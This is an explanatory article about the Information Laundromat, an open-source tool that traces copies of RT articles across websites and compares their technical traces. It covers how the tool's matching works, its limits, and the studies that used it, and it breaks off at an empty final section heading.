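# The Information Laundromat: a tool for tracing copied propaganda across websites

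## Information laundering and the origins of the tool

The Information Laundromat is a free, open-source web tool for finding where a text has reappeared online and whether the websites that carry it have something in common. It searches the web for pages with text similar to a given article, title or passage, and it compares technical traces, such as analytics codes and security certificates, across a given list of websites. Three organisations built it: the Alliance for Securing Democracy (ASD), then a programme of the German Marshall Fund of the United States (GMF); the University of Amsterdam; and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a non-profit that studies extremism and disinformation. They released it in May 2024 along with a study of RT, the Russian state-funded news outlet formerly called Russia Today. In the study, they used the tool to find roughly 400 web domains that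 had republished RT's articles.

### What the builders mean by laundering

The name comes from "information laundering", a term with no agreed definition. In *The Russian Propaganda Nesting Doll*, the study released with the tool, Schafer, Benzoni and colleagues (2024) use the term for the movement of information from an untrustworthy source to trusted outlets, where it gains credibility. They compare this with money laundering, in which illicit cash enters the financial system, moves between banks or financial products until nobody can tell whose it was, and ends up in an asset that yields funds that look legitimate.

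Their historical example is Operation Infektion, a Soviet campaign of the 1980s. The KGB used a newspaper in India as a front to publish the claim that the AIDS virus came from a US government laboratory in Frederick, Maryland. Others repeated the story, some knowing its origin and some not, and it ended up on the *CBS Evening News with Dan Rather*, one of the most trusted news programmes in the United States. As in money laundering, the Indian newspaper put the claim into circulation, the repetition hid its source, and the CBS broadcast made it look legitimate.

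Schafer and colleagues admit that RT fits this pattern less well. The KGB concealed its authorship, whereas RT publishes under its own name and does not hide who funds it. Some of the websites in the study also credit RT as the source of their text. Their owners could fairly argue that they launder information no more than the thousands of outlets that reprint Associated Press stories.

The builders keep the word anyway, for three reasons. First, readers who find an RT article on another site may not realise that the Russian government funded it, especially if the site has removed the credit or replaced it with a misleading one. Second, where governments or platforms block RT, reposting sites are the only way it can reach certain audiences, whatever the sites' owners intend. A Kremlin talking point also sounds more legitimate when it comes from a non-Russian outlet. Third, RT exists to influence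 foreign publics, so it benefits when its message becomes more visible with less of its branding attached, even if it never agreed to the copying.

All three reasons concern effects, and none requires an intention to deceive. This makes the idea looser than money laundering, where the launderer normally knows that the money is dirty. Schafer and colleagues use "information laundering" broadly, to mean republishing material from a distrusted source in ways that hide where it came from or lend it credibility. They generally leave out the sharing of links on social media, and they accept that the term suits some of their findings better than others. A copy that clearly credits RT is a hard case. It gets the text past a ban but hides nothing, so it counts as laundering only if the host site lends the article credibility, and an obscure aggregator has little to lend. The *Information Laundromat*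 entry in Bellingcat's online toolkit uses a narrower definition, limited to republication that masks or obscures the original publisher, which excludes credited copies.

### What the bans left open

Ukraine banned RT after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and Latvia and Lithuania blocked it in 2020. Many more restrictions followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. From 2 March, the European Union suspended RT's broadcasts and access to its content in all member states. Balint, Arcostanzo and colleagues (2022), in *RT Articles are Finding their Way to European Audiences*, point out that the sanctions apply to every means of distribution, including search engines and social media. Britain sanctioned RT's parent company, TV-Novosti, and Canada's regulator took the channel off the air. RT America stopped broadcasting after most US cable and satellite providers dropped it.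 YouTube blocked RT's channels and Reddit banned links to its website.

Blocks apply to a particular domain, channel or company, but anyone can paste the text of an article onto a page with a different address. Balint and colleagues at ISD followed RT articles about Ukrainians seeking refuge in Europe and kept finding them on other websites, often word for word. Euronews (2022) reported that the team found variations on RT's domain name, mirror sites (copies of a website hosted at a different address), sites that redirected visitors to RT, and sites that copied and pasted its articles. The copy-and-paste sites were the main route by which RT's content reached Europeans, and they were harder to spot than a mirror with RT's own layout.

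Schafer and colleagues cite NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, which found more than 250 RT documentaries about the war on over 100 YouTube channels. They also cite ASD's own research for the British regulator Ofcom, which found that people using search engines in the UK were four times more likely to come across RT content on an unaffiliated site than on RT itself.

Researchers now needed to know how RT's content still got through, not just what RT was publishing, and their usual method was too limited in scale to tell them. Journalists and academics, including the tool's builders, had relied on what the builders call "probing techniques", which are small-scale tests to detect and analyse networks of reposting sites. These tests can show how a particular network operates but not how many others exist, and a researcher who starts from a handful of articles or suspects will tend to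 find sites that resemble them. For the 2024 study, the team ran more than 1,500 RT articles through the Laundromat. They estimate that many of the sites it found would have taken tens of hours to detect by more manual methods.

The need to trace copied propaganda has continued since the first bans. Three years after the EU imposed its bans, enforcement still varied between member states, according to ISD's *The consequences are extremely serious*.

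### Building the tool and paying for it

ASD had an early version of the tool working by January 2023. That month its researchers, who were in the EU at the time, searched for copies of an RT article about Edward Snowden's reaction to reports that President Biden had mishandled classified documents. Microsoft's Bing blocked the RT original, but its top three results were identical or nearly identical copies. One of them led ASD to a network of more than 150 websites that posed as local news outlets in the United States.

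The three-way partnership seems to have come a little later, since in May 2024 the partners said they had worked together "over the past year". Peter Benzoni, an investigative data analyst at ASD, developed the tool. The University of Amsterdam took part through its Digital Methods Initiative, a research group under Richard Rogers that studies the web, and much of the early work for the RT study took place there. Kevin Reyes and Helena Schwertheim took part from ISD. Reyes, an open-source investigator, had co-written the 2022 case study, and the RT study credits Schwertheim as instrumental in the tool's development. It also credits Alicia Bargar and Matúš Solčány with helping to develop the tool.

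The money came from the European Media and Information Fund (EMIF), which pays for fact-checking, media literacy and research on disinformation. According to the fund's *Annual Progress Report 2024-2025*, the Calouste Gulbenkian Foundation in Lisbon and the European University Institute in Florence set it up with an initial €25 million from Google. By March 2025 the fund had approved about €18.1 million for 113 projects.

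Google's role as a donor is a little awkward because Google is part of what the tool examines. The Laundromat queries Google's search engine, and the RT study found copied articles both in Google's results and on YouTube, which Google owns. The fund says that donors have no part in its governance, no influence on which projects it selects and no rights in the results, and that outside experts score the applications. The RT study attributes part of the problem to "disinterest from tech companies" and cites YouTube and Reddit as its strongest evidence that content still gets past platform bans.

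The tool launched publicly on 30 May 2024, the date on ISD's *Information Laundromat tool detects banned Russian propaganda across hundreds of websites* (2024). The *New York Times* covered the findings. The partners call the software a "lead generation tool" in the launch announcement, the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *New Information Laundromat tool used to analyze how RT.com skirts sanctions*, meaning that investigators can use its results to decide where to look next, but not as proof by themselves.

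### Users and access

The builders designed the tool for journalists, academics and civil society groups, including fact-checkers. Anyone can run a single search for free. Uploading a file of web addresses for a batch search requires a registration code, which users must request by email, according to the tool's guide, the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *The Information Laundromat*. The Alliance also put the source code on GitHub, a site where programmers publish software, so that others can inspect it or run a copy.

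Craig Silverman, a ProPublica reporter who has covered online disinformation for years, reviewed the tool in September 2024. The Global Investigative Journalism Network reprinted his piece as *Look Inside the Open Source ‘Information Laundromat’ Tool for Examining Website Content*. Silverman ranked the tool among the most interesting free ones of its kind. Benzoni told him, "It's not supposed to automate your investigation." Silverman's main worry was that inexperienced users who don't understand how websites share servers and tracking codes can easily overstate a connection between two sites.

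Accounts differ on what happens to users' searches, which matters to reporters with a sensitive list of sites. Benzoni told Silverman that the tool did not, at the time, add the domains people entered to its comparison database. The guide's privacy notice, in a copy from January 2025, reserves the right to use submitted data and results for usage statistics and "potential corpus expansion", which would mean adding them to that database.

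Bellingcat added the tool to its toolkit, where it explains at length which website traces the tool compares and recommends that users know something about domain analysis first. An outside developer has also made an add-on for Maltego, a program that investigators use to chart links between people, companies and websites. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub topics*, an index of open-source projects, lists the add-on as a set of Maltego functions for "The Disinformation Laundromat", a name EMIF has also used for the tool. The add-on had four stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, and its developer had not changed it for about a year. Specialists have noticed the Laundromat, but these sources don't show how many people use it.

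The Alliance for Securing Democracy (ASD) was itself a heavy user of the tool, and followed articles from RT's German-language service with it before an election in Germany. ASD's *Guarding the US Election Against Russian Information Laundering* describes a public dashboard it built for the 2024 US election. Each day ASD ran new RT articles from Hamilton 2.0, its tracker of state media, through the Laundromat to see where they had resurfaced.

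The original Hamilton dashboard, Hamilton 68, was controversial. It began in 2017 and followed about 600 Twitter accounts that ASD linked to Russian influence efforts but did not name. In January 2023 the journalist Matt Taibbi, citing internal Twitter emails, charged that most of the accounts belonged to ordinary people and that ASD had passed off their opinions as Russian activity. ASD replied that it had always said Russia did not control all of the accounts, and that the press had misdescribed the dashboard. The Laundromat is easier to check, since ASD published its code and the RT study includes a list of domains that anyone can visit. But a careless user could misread its results in the same way, by mistaking a list of websites that carried RT's text for a list of Russian fronts.

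### The tool in late 2026

ASD, one of the three partners that built the Laundromat, has merged into another, ISD. ISD (2025) announced on 4 December 2025 that ASD would leave the German Marshall Fund and join ISD's American arm, ISD-US, on 1 January 2026. In ASD's *ASD and ISD-US Announce Merger*, managing director David Salvo called this the end of ASD "as a formal initiative". ASD's old website remains online as an archive and, according to ASD, will stay up "for the foreseeable future".

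The merger's effect on the tool is unclear. The merger statement contains one passing reference to a jointly developed tool for mapping Russian propaganda networks, presumably the Laundromat, and nothing about who would maintain it. Salvo is the only ASD staff member named in the statement as joining ISD-US, so it is also unclear from the statement where Benzoni went. ISD does not mention the tool in its description of its American work. The tool is also absent from the Carnegie Corporation's *Institute for Strategic Dialogue-US*, a record of grants from June 2026, one of which will help ISD-US expand an AI-powered analytics platform for monitoring threats to US elections. EMIF, the tool's original funder, is also winding down and supports projects only until 2026.

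Bellingcat still listed the tool in May 2026, and its entry describes an experimental image search that Silverman did not mention in 2024, which suggests that development continued for a while after the launch. Neither ASD nor ISD has said in these statements who maintains the website and the code, or whether anyone does.

This matters to most users only if the site breaks. Those who need batch searches may be affected sooner, because the guide tells them to request a registration code from an ASD address and to send data-protection requests to Benzoni at the German Marshall Fund, which ASD has left. Another organisation could host its own version of the published code, but it would have to arrange its own access to the search engines and plagiarism checker that the text search depends on.

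## How the tool finds copied text and links between websites

The Laundromat has two main functions, which run separately. The content similarity search takes a text, and the metadata similarity search takes a list of websites. An investigator can use the first to find sites that carry an RT article, then the second to check whether any of them seem to have the same operator. The experimental image search takes the web address of a picture, and Bellingcat warns that it may be unreliable.

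### Searching for copies of a text

The easiest way to run a text search is to paste in an article's web address. The tool then extracts the title and text, though ASD warns in its guide that this fails on some websites. Users can instead type in a title, a passage or both, and combine terms with AND and OR.

The tool runs the plagiarism checker only if the query is longer than 15 words. Many headlines are shorter, so a search by title alone will often run without it. Bellingcat seems to be simplifying when it gives 15 words as the minimum for any text search, since ASD's own example of a poor query is two words long.

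The user also picks a country and a language. When a service doesn't support a choice, the tool defaults to the United States and English. A search for copies in Slovak might therefore run partly as an American search in English without the user noticing.

The tool passes the query to other services because it has no web index of its own. Schafer and colleagues list four search engines: Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian engine Yandex. The tool also queries GDELT (the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone), which logs online news and broadcasts from around the world, and Copyscape, a plagiarism checker that compares a text with its own index of web pages. Users can choose which services to include.

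The tool takes only the first 40 results from each of four search engines, so one query yields at most 160 links before duplicates are removed. It doesn't score copies that rank lower, or those on sites that the engines have not indexed or have removed from their listings. Schafer and colleagues note that engines may rank a site lower because it plagiarises, so a site could copy RT every day and still not show up. An empty result therefore shows only that the engines returned no copy near the top of their listings, and a copy may still exist.

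The tool returns a searchable table of results. Each row gives a link, its domain, the title and a snippet of text, the services that found it, and a match score. The tool also flags domains that appear on certain lists of known sites. Users can export the table as a spreadsheet, and Benzoni suggested to Silverman that people with many results group them with a pivot table to see, for instance, how often each domain appears. He also said results scoring 70% or more are likely to be of most interest, although the RT study used a more elaborate set of cut-offs.

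### How the match score works

Search engines return many pages that relate to a query but do not copy it. To find the copies, the tool scores each result using Ratcliff/Obershelp matching, also called gestalt pattern matching. John Ratcliff and John Obershelp devised the method in 1983 so that educational software could accept correct answers with typing mistakes.

*Pattern Matching* (Ratcliff and Metzener, 1988) describes the procedure. The program finds the longest run of characters that the two texts share, then looks for the longest shared run to the left of it and the longest to the right. It repeats this on the remaining pieces until they have nothing in common. The score is 2M/T, where M is the number of matched characters and T is the total number of characters in both texts.

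For example, WIKIMEDIA and WIKIMANIA have nine letters each. Their longest shared run is the five letters WIKIM, with nothing to its left. To its right, EDIA and ANIA share IA, which adds two letters. The remaining ED and AN have no letters in common. M is therefore 7 and T is 18, so the score is 14/18, or 78%. Ratcliff and Metzener's own example compares Pennsylvania with the misspelling Pencilvaneya. These share "lvan", "Pen" and the final "a", which is eight of the twelve letters in each word, and score 67%.

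Copied text still scores high after light editing. If a site inserts a 300-character paragraph into the middle of a 3,000-character article, the text on both sides of it still matches and the score is 95%. If the site cuts the last third of the article instead, the score is 80%.

Changing the order of the text lowers the score more, because the program compares text to the left of a match only with text to the left of it in the other article, and does the same on the right. If a site copied every word of an article but swapped its two halves, the copy would score around 50%. Rewording also lowers the score, by breaking long runs of matching text into short ones, and Benzoni warned in 2023 that AI rephrasing would make copies harder to detect (Poynter, 2023).

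The formula also explains why whole web pages score lower than they should. ASD cautions that scores are less accurate when the user enters a web address, because pages often carry sidebars and other text around the article. Suppose a site reposts a 3,000-character article unchanged, on a page with another 3,000 characters of menus and unrelated headlines. All 3,000 characters of the article match, but the two texts together are 9,000 characters long, so the score is 6,000/9,000, or 67%, which is below Benzoni's 70% mark. In this example, the score falls below 70% once the surrounding text exceeds about 2,570 characters.

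A score of 67% can come from either a complete copy on a cluttered page or a partial copy on a clean one, and the user has to open the page to find out which. The score does not mean that the site copied two thirds of the article.

ASD says scores are "very accurate" when the user enters a passage. This can only be true if the tool compares the passage with text of similar length. A 300-character passage compared with a 3,000-character article that contains it would score only 18%. ASD describes the score in the results table as "the percentage of the title or snippet that matches the provided input", which suggests that the tool often compares the query with the short extract in the table rather than the full page.

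The passage also needs to be distinctive. ASD's example of a bad query is "Xi Jinping", which brings up many pages with a score of 100%, few of them useful. The score is correct because the name matches, but many people write about Xi Jinping without copying each other. A long sentence with unusual phrasing is a much better query.

These figures illustrate the standard formula, and the tool's own scores may differ somewhat. ASD's guide names the method but not the software, and small programming choices affect the result. For example, Python's widely available *difflib* module, which uses a similar method, scores "tide" against "diet" at 25% but "diet" against "tide" at 50%, because it picks the earliest match when several are equally long. By default, it also ignores very common characters when looking for matches in texts of 200 characters or more. Most letters of the alphabet are that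 common in an English article, so a program that compared articles letter by letter with this setting on could miss shared passages and score an edited copy too low.

Apart from such quirks, the formula treats the two texts alike, so it cannot show which came first. Silverman tested the tool with a page he knew was a near copy of a news article published elsewhere. The tool found the original and scored the pair at 97%. He would have got much the same score if he had entered the original and the tool had found the copy. The columns that ASD describes do not include a publication date either.

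ASD says that determining where a text came from is outside the tool's scope, and that a match is not evidence of a relationship between the two sites. Both might have copied a third site, for example. On the dashboard for the 2024 US election, ASD also warned users not to infer intent or coordination, because some sites republish state media unknowingly or for reasons unrelated to disinformation.

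### Comparing the technical traces of websites

The metadata search looks for links between websites, which the text search does not establish. ASD called it "domain forensics matching" in what appears to be an older version of its guide. The user enters one or more domains. For each one, the tool reads the site's source code, looks up where the site is hosted, and extracts indicators, which are traces that may link it to another site. Bellingcat lists 64 kinds of indicator. Some come from Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet, and others from URLScan, a website scanner that the user can switch on or off.

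The tool then compares the indicators of the entered sites with one another and with those of roughly 10,000 domains it has already processed. Silverman found it most useful for a group of sites that an investigator already suspects are connected. With a single site, the tool can still extract the analytics codes and check for matches in the stored set. The user can also look up the codes in larger databases such as DNSlytics.

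That set is a selection of websites that, according to ASD, interest open-source researchers. ASD says that including a site implies neither approval nor criticism, and it invites requests to add or remove sites. A newly built network will match nothing in the set unless it shares a trace with a site that a researcher has already selected.

Benzoni said in 2024 that the tool did not add users' domains to this set, although the privacy notice allows it. The apparently older version of the guide has the same notice, so ASD may have reserved the right early on and never used it.

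The results fill two tables, one showing which indicators each site has and the other showing which ones the sites share. Colours mark each indicator's tier, the tool's ranking of how strongly a match suggests a link. These are typical examples from Bellingcat's list:

| Tier | Indicator | What it is | Why a match may mean little |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (strong) | Google Analytics ID | A code that sends a site's visitor statistics to a particular account | A marketing agency may use one code for several clients |
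| 1 (strong) | Domain certificate | A digital document that vouches for a site's identity on secure connections and may cover several domains | Some protection services issue one certificate to many unrelated customers |
| 2 (moderate) | Subnet | A block of related IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the internet | Large internet providers host many different clients in one block |
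| 2 (moderate) | ads.txt file | A public list of the companies that may sell a site's advertising space | The big advertising networks appear on a great many sites |
| 3 (weak) | Content management system | The software used to publish the site, such as WordPress | Hundreds of millions of sites use WordPress |
| 3 (weak) | CSS classes | Named style rules that control how a page looks | Sites built with the same popular framework share many of them |

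Benzoni told Silverman that the tool flags two sites for similar CSS classes only if the classes are more than 90% alike. This filters out sites that share only a few common style rules. The tool could still flag the sites of two strangers who bought the same website template and barely changed it.

### When a strong match is false

ASD includes the words "WHEN VALID" in its description of every tier. The tier indicates how strong the evidence from a valid match would be, and the user has to work out whether the match is valid.

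Cloudflare is the most common source of false matches. To protect websites from attacks that try to overwhelm them with traffic, the company routes visitors through its own servers, so anyone who looks up a site's IP address sees Cloudflare's address instead. Cloudflare may also put many customers on the same certificate. Two unrelated sites that use Cloudflare can therefore match on both IP address and certificate, which are tier 1 indicators in Bellingcat's list. Shared hosting causes similar trouble. Companies such as Bluehost keep costs down by putting many customers on one server, so hundreds of unrelated sites may share an IP address.

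ASD gives an example of how to deal with this. An analyst finds that several disinformation websites have the same Facebook Pixel ID, a code that site owners use to measure how well their Facebook advertisements work. The sites also share IP addresses and certificates with each other and with many other sites. The analyst then discovers that this overlap comes from Cloudflare, and drops the other sites from the network. The analyst keeps the Pixel match, because using Cloudflare does not give two sites the same Pixel ID.

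The analyst then looks for more evidence and finds that the sites share verification IDs, which are codes that owners place on their pages to prove to a company such as Google that they control the site. This step is necessary because, as Bellingcat points out, an advertising agency can use one Pixel for many clients, so a shared Pixel might lead to the agency rather than to a common owner.

Simply counting matches is also risky, because a single fact about hosting can look like four pieces of evidence. Two unrelated sites on one server will share an IP address, a subnet, the company that owns their range of addresses, and their neighbours on the server, and the tool has a separate indicator for each of these. Indicators that arise in different ways are stronger evidence together. ASD's example of a high-confidence link is a shared Google Analytics ID plus a shared certificate specific to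 the sites in question.

ASD and Bellingcat place WHOIS information, the public record of a domain's registration, in different tiers. ASD puts it in tier 1, while Bellingcat lists three WHOIS items, all in tier 3: the company that registered the domain, the registration date, and the server that holds the record. They may be referring to different parts of the record. A registrant's name or email address can point to a particular person, whereas a registration company like GoDaddy serves many unrelated customers.

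Registration data can reveal links between websites. Benzoni described a network of fake local news sites, including Little Rock AR News and Albuquerque Breaking News, that investigators uncovered because the sites shared registration information, Poynter reported. But Bellingcat's list has no entry for the registrant's name or contact details, so users may want to look those up themselves.

ASD and Bellingcat also differ on meta tags (short descriptions in a page's code) and response headers (technical details that a server sends with a page), which ASD places in tier 2 and Bellingcat in tier 3. Bellingcat's page is more recent, and its labels, such as "1-ga_id" for a Google Analytics ID, look like the tool's own, so ASD may have downgraded these indicators after writing its guide.

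Some placements are odd whichever list is right. Bellingcat's tier 1 includes the domain suffix, such as ".com" or ".ru", which millions of unrelated sites share. Its tier 3 includes WordPress user accounts, although Bellingcat notes that finding the same custom account on several sites strongly suggests shared ownership or staff. Someone relying only on the colours would therefore treat a shared ".com" as stronger evidence of a link than an unusually named editor who appears on both sites.

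## What researchers found with it

The most detailed published use of the Laundromat is the RT study released with the tool in May 2024. Schafer and colleagues ran the text search on 1,547 English-language RT articles from 2023: all 490 of the year's opinion pieces, 497 articles with "Zelensky" in the headline and 560 with "NATO". They chose opinion pieces because these tend to be longer than news reports and have more distinctive headlines and openings, so a close match is less likely to be a coincidence. RT's opinion pieces also have bylines, which its news reports rarely do, and a byline that also appears on another site is good evidence of where the text came from. The team added the other two samples to look for sites with a geopolitical motive for copying RT.

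The researchers set the searches to the United States and to Belgium, where the EU has its main institutions, to see whether the EU's ban on RT also affected copies of its content.

### From 60,000 links to 386 domains

The searches returned more than 60,000 links on about 3,600 domains. The team calculated each domain's average match score and set a lower threshold for domains with more links, because a single middling match can easily be chance, but several on the same site are more suspicious. The threshold was 80% for domains with one link, 70% for those with two, and 60% for those with three or more.

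That left 391 domains. A manual review removed five, which had all matched the same short RT item about Finland joining NATO. The team estimated that a more thorough check would remove at most about 20 of the remaining 386. They still thought the list was more likely to be too short than too long. Clutter on a page lowers the score of a genuine copy, and the tool is less likely to catch translated or heavily altered articles.

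After filtering, the opinion pieces produced 4.7 links per article, compared with 2.5 for the Zelensky sample and 2.4 for the NATO sample. This may be because reposting sites prefer opinion, or because the tool is better at matching long, distinctive texts.

The American searches found 330 of the 386 domains and the Belgian searches found 321, so 265 turned up in both. RT's own website usually appeared in the American results and was absent from the Belgian ones. The search engines were therefore complying with the sanctions on RT's domain, but this had little effect on whether the copies appeared.

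Schafer and colleagues conclude that RT's content was "widely available" in Europe, which is fair if it means that people could find it. But the tool searches for an article's own words, so a copy that comes up for RT's exact headline may never come up for someone in Brussels looking for news about Ukraine. The queried articles were also all in English, while Belgium's largest outlets publish in French, Dutch and German. The team did not try to measure how many people read the copies, and expected some sites to have negligible audiences.

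### Who carried RT's articles

Three sites, Azerbaycan24, PressBee and The Press United, account for about a third of the links in the study's appendix. Azerbaycan24 often credited RT at the very end of its articles, where few readers would notice.

The number of links to a site in the appendix shows how often the search engines returned it, not how much RT material it published. The men's interest site Man Stuff News has two links, although its world news section came almost entirely from RT. Yoga Esoteric, a site that mixes yoga with conspiracy theories, has three, but the researchers found dozens more RT articles when they looked through it themselves.

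At least 88 of the domains were aggregators, which collect articles from other outlets. Some do this openly and carry a wide range of sources. Shafaqna, a network that describes its mission as representing Shia Muslims, has more than 100 subdomains and fills many of them through RSS, a format that lets one site receive another's new articles automatically. It carried major Western outlets as well as everything RT published. An RT article could appear through such a feed without anyone choosing or even reading it.

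State-backed media in Cambodia, Lebanon, Namibia, Nigeria, Yemen and Zimbabwe also republished RT, though Iranian outlets did so most. The team found no copies on Chinese state media but found eight on Al Manar, the television channel of the Lebanese group Hezbollah. They asked whether Al Manar had a content-sharing agreement with RT, since a large international broadcaster seemed unlikely to copy RT without RT's knowledge. This argument is weak because Infowars, the American conspiracy site, also has a large audience, and BuzzFeed reported in 2017 that it was republishing RT without permission.

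Alongside posts about scripture and candlemaking, a Christian ministry in Lubbock, Texas, had published an RT article that blamed Western sanctions for a lack of aid after the earthquake in Syria. The researchers considered it a one-off. They also found RT look-alike pages on expired domains that had belonged to businesses such as a formal-wear shop and a payment processor. The domains' home pages advertised what seemed to be a Chinese lottery, with no way to navigate between them and the look-alike pages. The team suspected a scheme to manipulate search rankings but could not establish the purpose.

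The team could not establish intent for most of the other sites either. In a quick check, they found that fewer than half of the sites had any way of earning money, which would be an obvious motive. They assumed that most were not part of a coordinated effort.

### The mirror site that got past two bans

One domain on the list has a documented tie to RT. TV-Novosti, RT's parent company, registered swentr[.]site on 5 March 2022, three days after the EU ban. (The name is "rtnews" backwards, and the brackets prevent accidental clicks.) The site is a full copy of RT's. The evidence of ownership is the registration record, not a match score, and ISD had identified the site before the study.

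The text search found only nine direct links to the mirror, all in Bing results for the United States. It found the mirror far more often through Reddit. Reddit bans links to RT's domain, so users posted links to the mirror, swentr[.]site, instead. Google blocks RT's domain in the EU but doesn't block Reddit, so searches set to Belgium returned Reddit posts that linked to the mirror.

Schafer and colleagues found possible RT material in more than 60 Reddit communities. Nearly half of it came from two, r/EndlessWar and r/NewsWithJingjing, where most of the links went to the mirror site swentr[.]site. If the team had included these links in its domain counts, the mirror would almost certainly have been among the 20 most observed domains. The posts appeared only in Google's results. Google had recently announced an expanded partnership with Reddit, and the researchers suggest the two may be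 connected, but they did not test this.

### Problems in the published tables

The study's tables don't quite match its stated method. The appendix has 388 rows, not 386, and 25 of them show an average score below the 60% cut-off, including Telegram's t.me (56.7%) and Facebook (59.4%). All 25 have a median of at least 60%, and three other domains have a median below 60% but an average above it. The team may therefore have included domains that met the cut-off on either figure, although the text mentions only the average. One domain shouldn't have qualified either way, because its only link scored 60% and needed 80%.

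The financial blog Zero Hedge is also in the appendix, with an average score of 59.7%. According to a footnote in the study, the team left it off the list because its average was too low. The team left X off for the same reason, since users add their own comments to links and this lowers the score, but it kept Telegram and Facebook.

The link counts are also inconsistent. The results table gives 2,312 links for the opinion pieces, 1,228 for Zelensky and 1,319 for NATO, which add up to 4,859, but the stated total is 5,792. Counting links shared between samples only once would make the total smaller than the sum, not larger. The rows of the appendix add up to about 4,230. The Belgian searches found 321 domains according to the method section but 316 according to the summary.

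Without the 25 low averages and the single link at 60%, the list would have 362 domains, so "roughly 400" is a little high.

Which domains are on the list matters more. They include ReliefWeb, the United Nations' humanitarian information service, with three links and an average score of 62.1%. The OECD's website on AI policy has one link, at 87.3%, and so does the African service of Voice of America, the US government's broadcaster, at 81.8%. A subdomain of RT's own website is also on the list, with 31 links. ReliefWeb or Voice of America may have quoted the same official statement as RT, and an automated feed may have put an RT headline on the OECD's site, but the scores alone can't show whether that happened.

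Another entry, scottritterextra.com, bears the name of Scott Ritter, a former UN weapons inspector who writes opinion pieces for RT. If Ritter posted his own article there, it would hardly count as laundering.

About a third of the rows in the appendix are based on a single link, and the researchers confirmed only some of the domains by hand. They call the appendix a starting point and say that each domain needs to be examined individually. Using the list as a blocklist without those checks would block ReliefWeb, which is one of the domains listed.

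### Tracing a Polish blog back to Moscow

In a smaller investigation from early 2024, researchers from the University of Amsterdam and Nicolaus Copernicus University in Toruń used both functions of an early version of the tool to study Lega Artis, a Polish blog. The blog began as the website of an obscure law firm. In February 2022 it became a self-described "independent informational portal" and began publishing articles hostile to Ukraine. According to the German Marshall Fund's *From Russia With Spin*, it averaged nearly 10,000 page views a day.

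The first step, a metadata search, found two Google AdSense IDs on the site. These codes identify the account that Google pays for advertisements. One of them also appeared on two other news blogs, News na Dziś and Daily Blitz, which the team confirmed with DNSlytics. A shared AdSense ID is stronger evidence than shared hosting, because a site that displays someone else's ID sends its advertising income to that person. Some of the sites also linked to one another in their footers. During the study, a celebrity gossip site, Plotkosfera, joined the same advertising account.

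The team then used a separate program to collect the titles and addresses of the articles on the three news blogs. Of the 3,066 articles that Lega Artis had published by January 2024, about 970 also appeared on Daily Blitz and 384 on News na Dziś. The overlap confirmed that the blogs shared material but did not show where it came from.

The researchers ran a sample of Lega Artis articles about President Zelensky through the text search. The Polish text of one article partly matched a page on a little-known site that quoted a report by RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency. The researchers translated the article into Russian and searched again, and the tool found the same article on RIA Novosti's site. They did the same with the rest of the sample and traced every story to Russian state media, mostly RIA Novosti. The German Marshall Fund lists six stories but does not give the sample size.

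The researchers took the decisive step themselves by translating between Polish and Russian. The tool compares characters, so it finds almost nothing in common between a Polish translation and its Russian original. The researchers knew which language to try because a partial match had already pointed them to RIA Novosti. Without such a hint, they would have had to guess the language of the original.

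Kamila Koronska, one of the researchers, told the University of Amsterdam that the work showed that the EU's restrictions were "mostly symbolic", because outlets could get around them so easily. The Polish case shows that a determined site can evade them, but not whether Russian outlets kept their audience. Later research in Germany on that question points to a different conclusion.

### A dashboard with different thresholds

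In September 2024, the Alliance for Securing Democracy (ASD) launched a dashboard for the US election that covered RT's English and Spanish services. It showed which sites reposted RT most often and which search engines had found them, and it let users look up individual articles. ASD hoped to spot laundering sites before they reached a wide American audience.

The rules for including a domain differed from those of the RT study:

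| Links found on the domain | Average score needed in the RT study | Average score needed on the dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% or more | Above 90% |
| 2 | 70% or more | Above 75% |
| 3 to 5 | 60% or more | Above 75% |
| 6 to 9 | 60% or more | Above 60% |
| 10 or more | 60% or more | Any |

The dashboard also dropped every individual result that scored 60% or less. Its rules were stricter for sites that appeared rarely and looser for those that appeared often. Applying them to the appendix of the RT study would remove ReliefWeb, the OECD site and Voice of America, along with half of the domains that had only one link. Telegram, with 37 links, would now qualify. The rules look like an improvement, since the doubtful entries in the appendix tend to have few links.

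The Alliance for Securing Democracy called the dashboard a "frontline defense" against foreign manipulation. The Alliance's descriptions of the project include no results, such as how many new sites the dashboard found or whether anyone acted on them, so it is hard to judge how well it worked as a defense.

### RT's German service before an election

The Alliance for Securing Democracy (ASD) did another one-off study before the German election of 23 February 2025. It searched for matches to a random sample of 445 articles that RT's German-language service, RT Deutsch, published in 2024. After ASD discarded results with a match score below 60%, 148 domains remained that had probably reposted or cited at least one of the articles. ASD found matches for ten or more of the articles on 24 of these domains.

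The most frequent match was an obscure message board with 260 users, where an automated feed seemed to do all the posting. The second most frequent was a site in the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that the French agency Viginum had exposed in 2024. Shafaqna appeared again, but its German site showed only snippets and linked to RT Deutsch's official address, which most German readers could not open, so a match on a site like this does not mean the full article got past the ban.

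The new discovery was that podcast sites carried RT Deutsch's audio versions of its articles. Seven of the 24 domains were podcast sites, and ASD followed these up and found about 50 with the recordings. Few people seem to have listened. On one site, RT Deutsch had published more than 5,000 episodes and had three subscribers. Another site ranked its podcast in the top 1% worldwide, but that ranking may be unreliable, because the site also put a German Marshall Fund podcast in the top 5% well over a year after its last episode. One RT Deutsch recording, about Norway's return to cash, did reach a larger audience on YouTube, where an unaffiliated channel posted it and it drew more than 135,000 views.

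ASD found the most important route without the tool, by collecting the links that RT Deutsch's own X account had posted over about a year. These included links to 14 mirror sites, which the account had shared more than 8,800 times. RT Deutsch's official address was only the ninth most shared. The account switched to new mirrors during the year, possibly because internet providers had blocked the old ones.

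The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) did not use the Laundromat for its companion study, but it did estimate the traffic to such mirrors. Maristany de las Casas and Reyes (2025), in *The achilles' heel of EU's media sanctions*, identified 20 mirror domains and 11 subdomains. Thirteen of these 31 addresses opened through all three of Germany's largest internet providers, and the fourth-largest provider blocked none of them. Together the mirrors drew about a third of the visitors that RT Deutsch's website had before the sanctions. Enforcement was clearly patchy, but losing two thirds of those visitors is more than a symbolic effect. Six months later, ISD's *Holding the line*, an audit of the ban across the EU, found most of the sanctioned outlets still active and accessible.

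### Use by other groups

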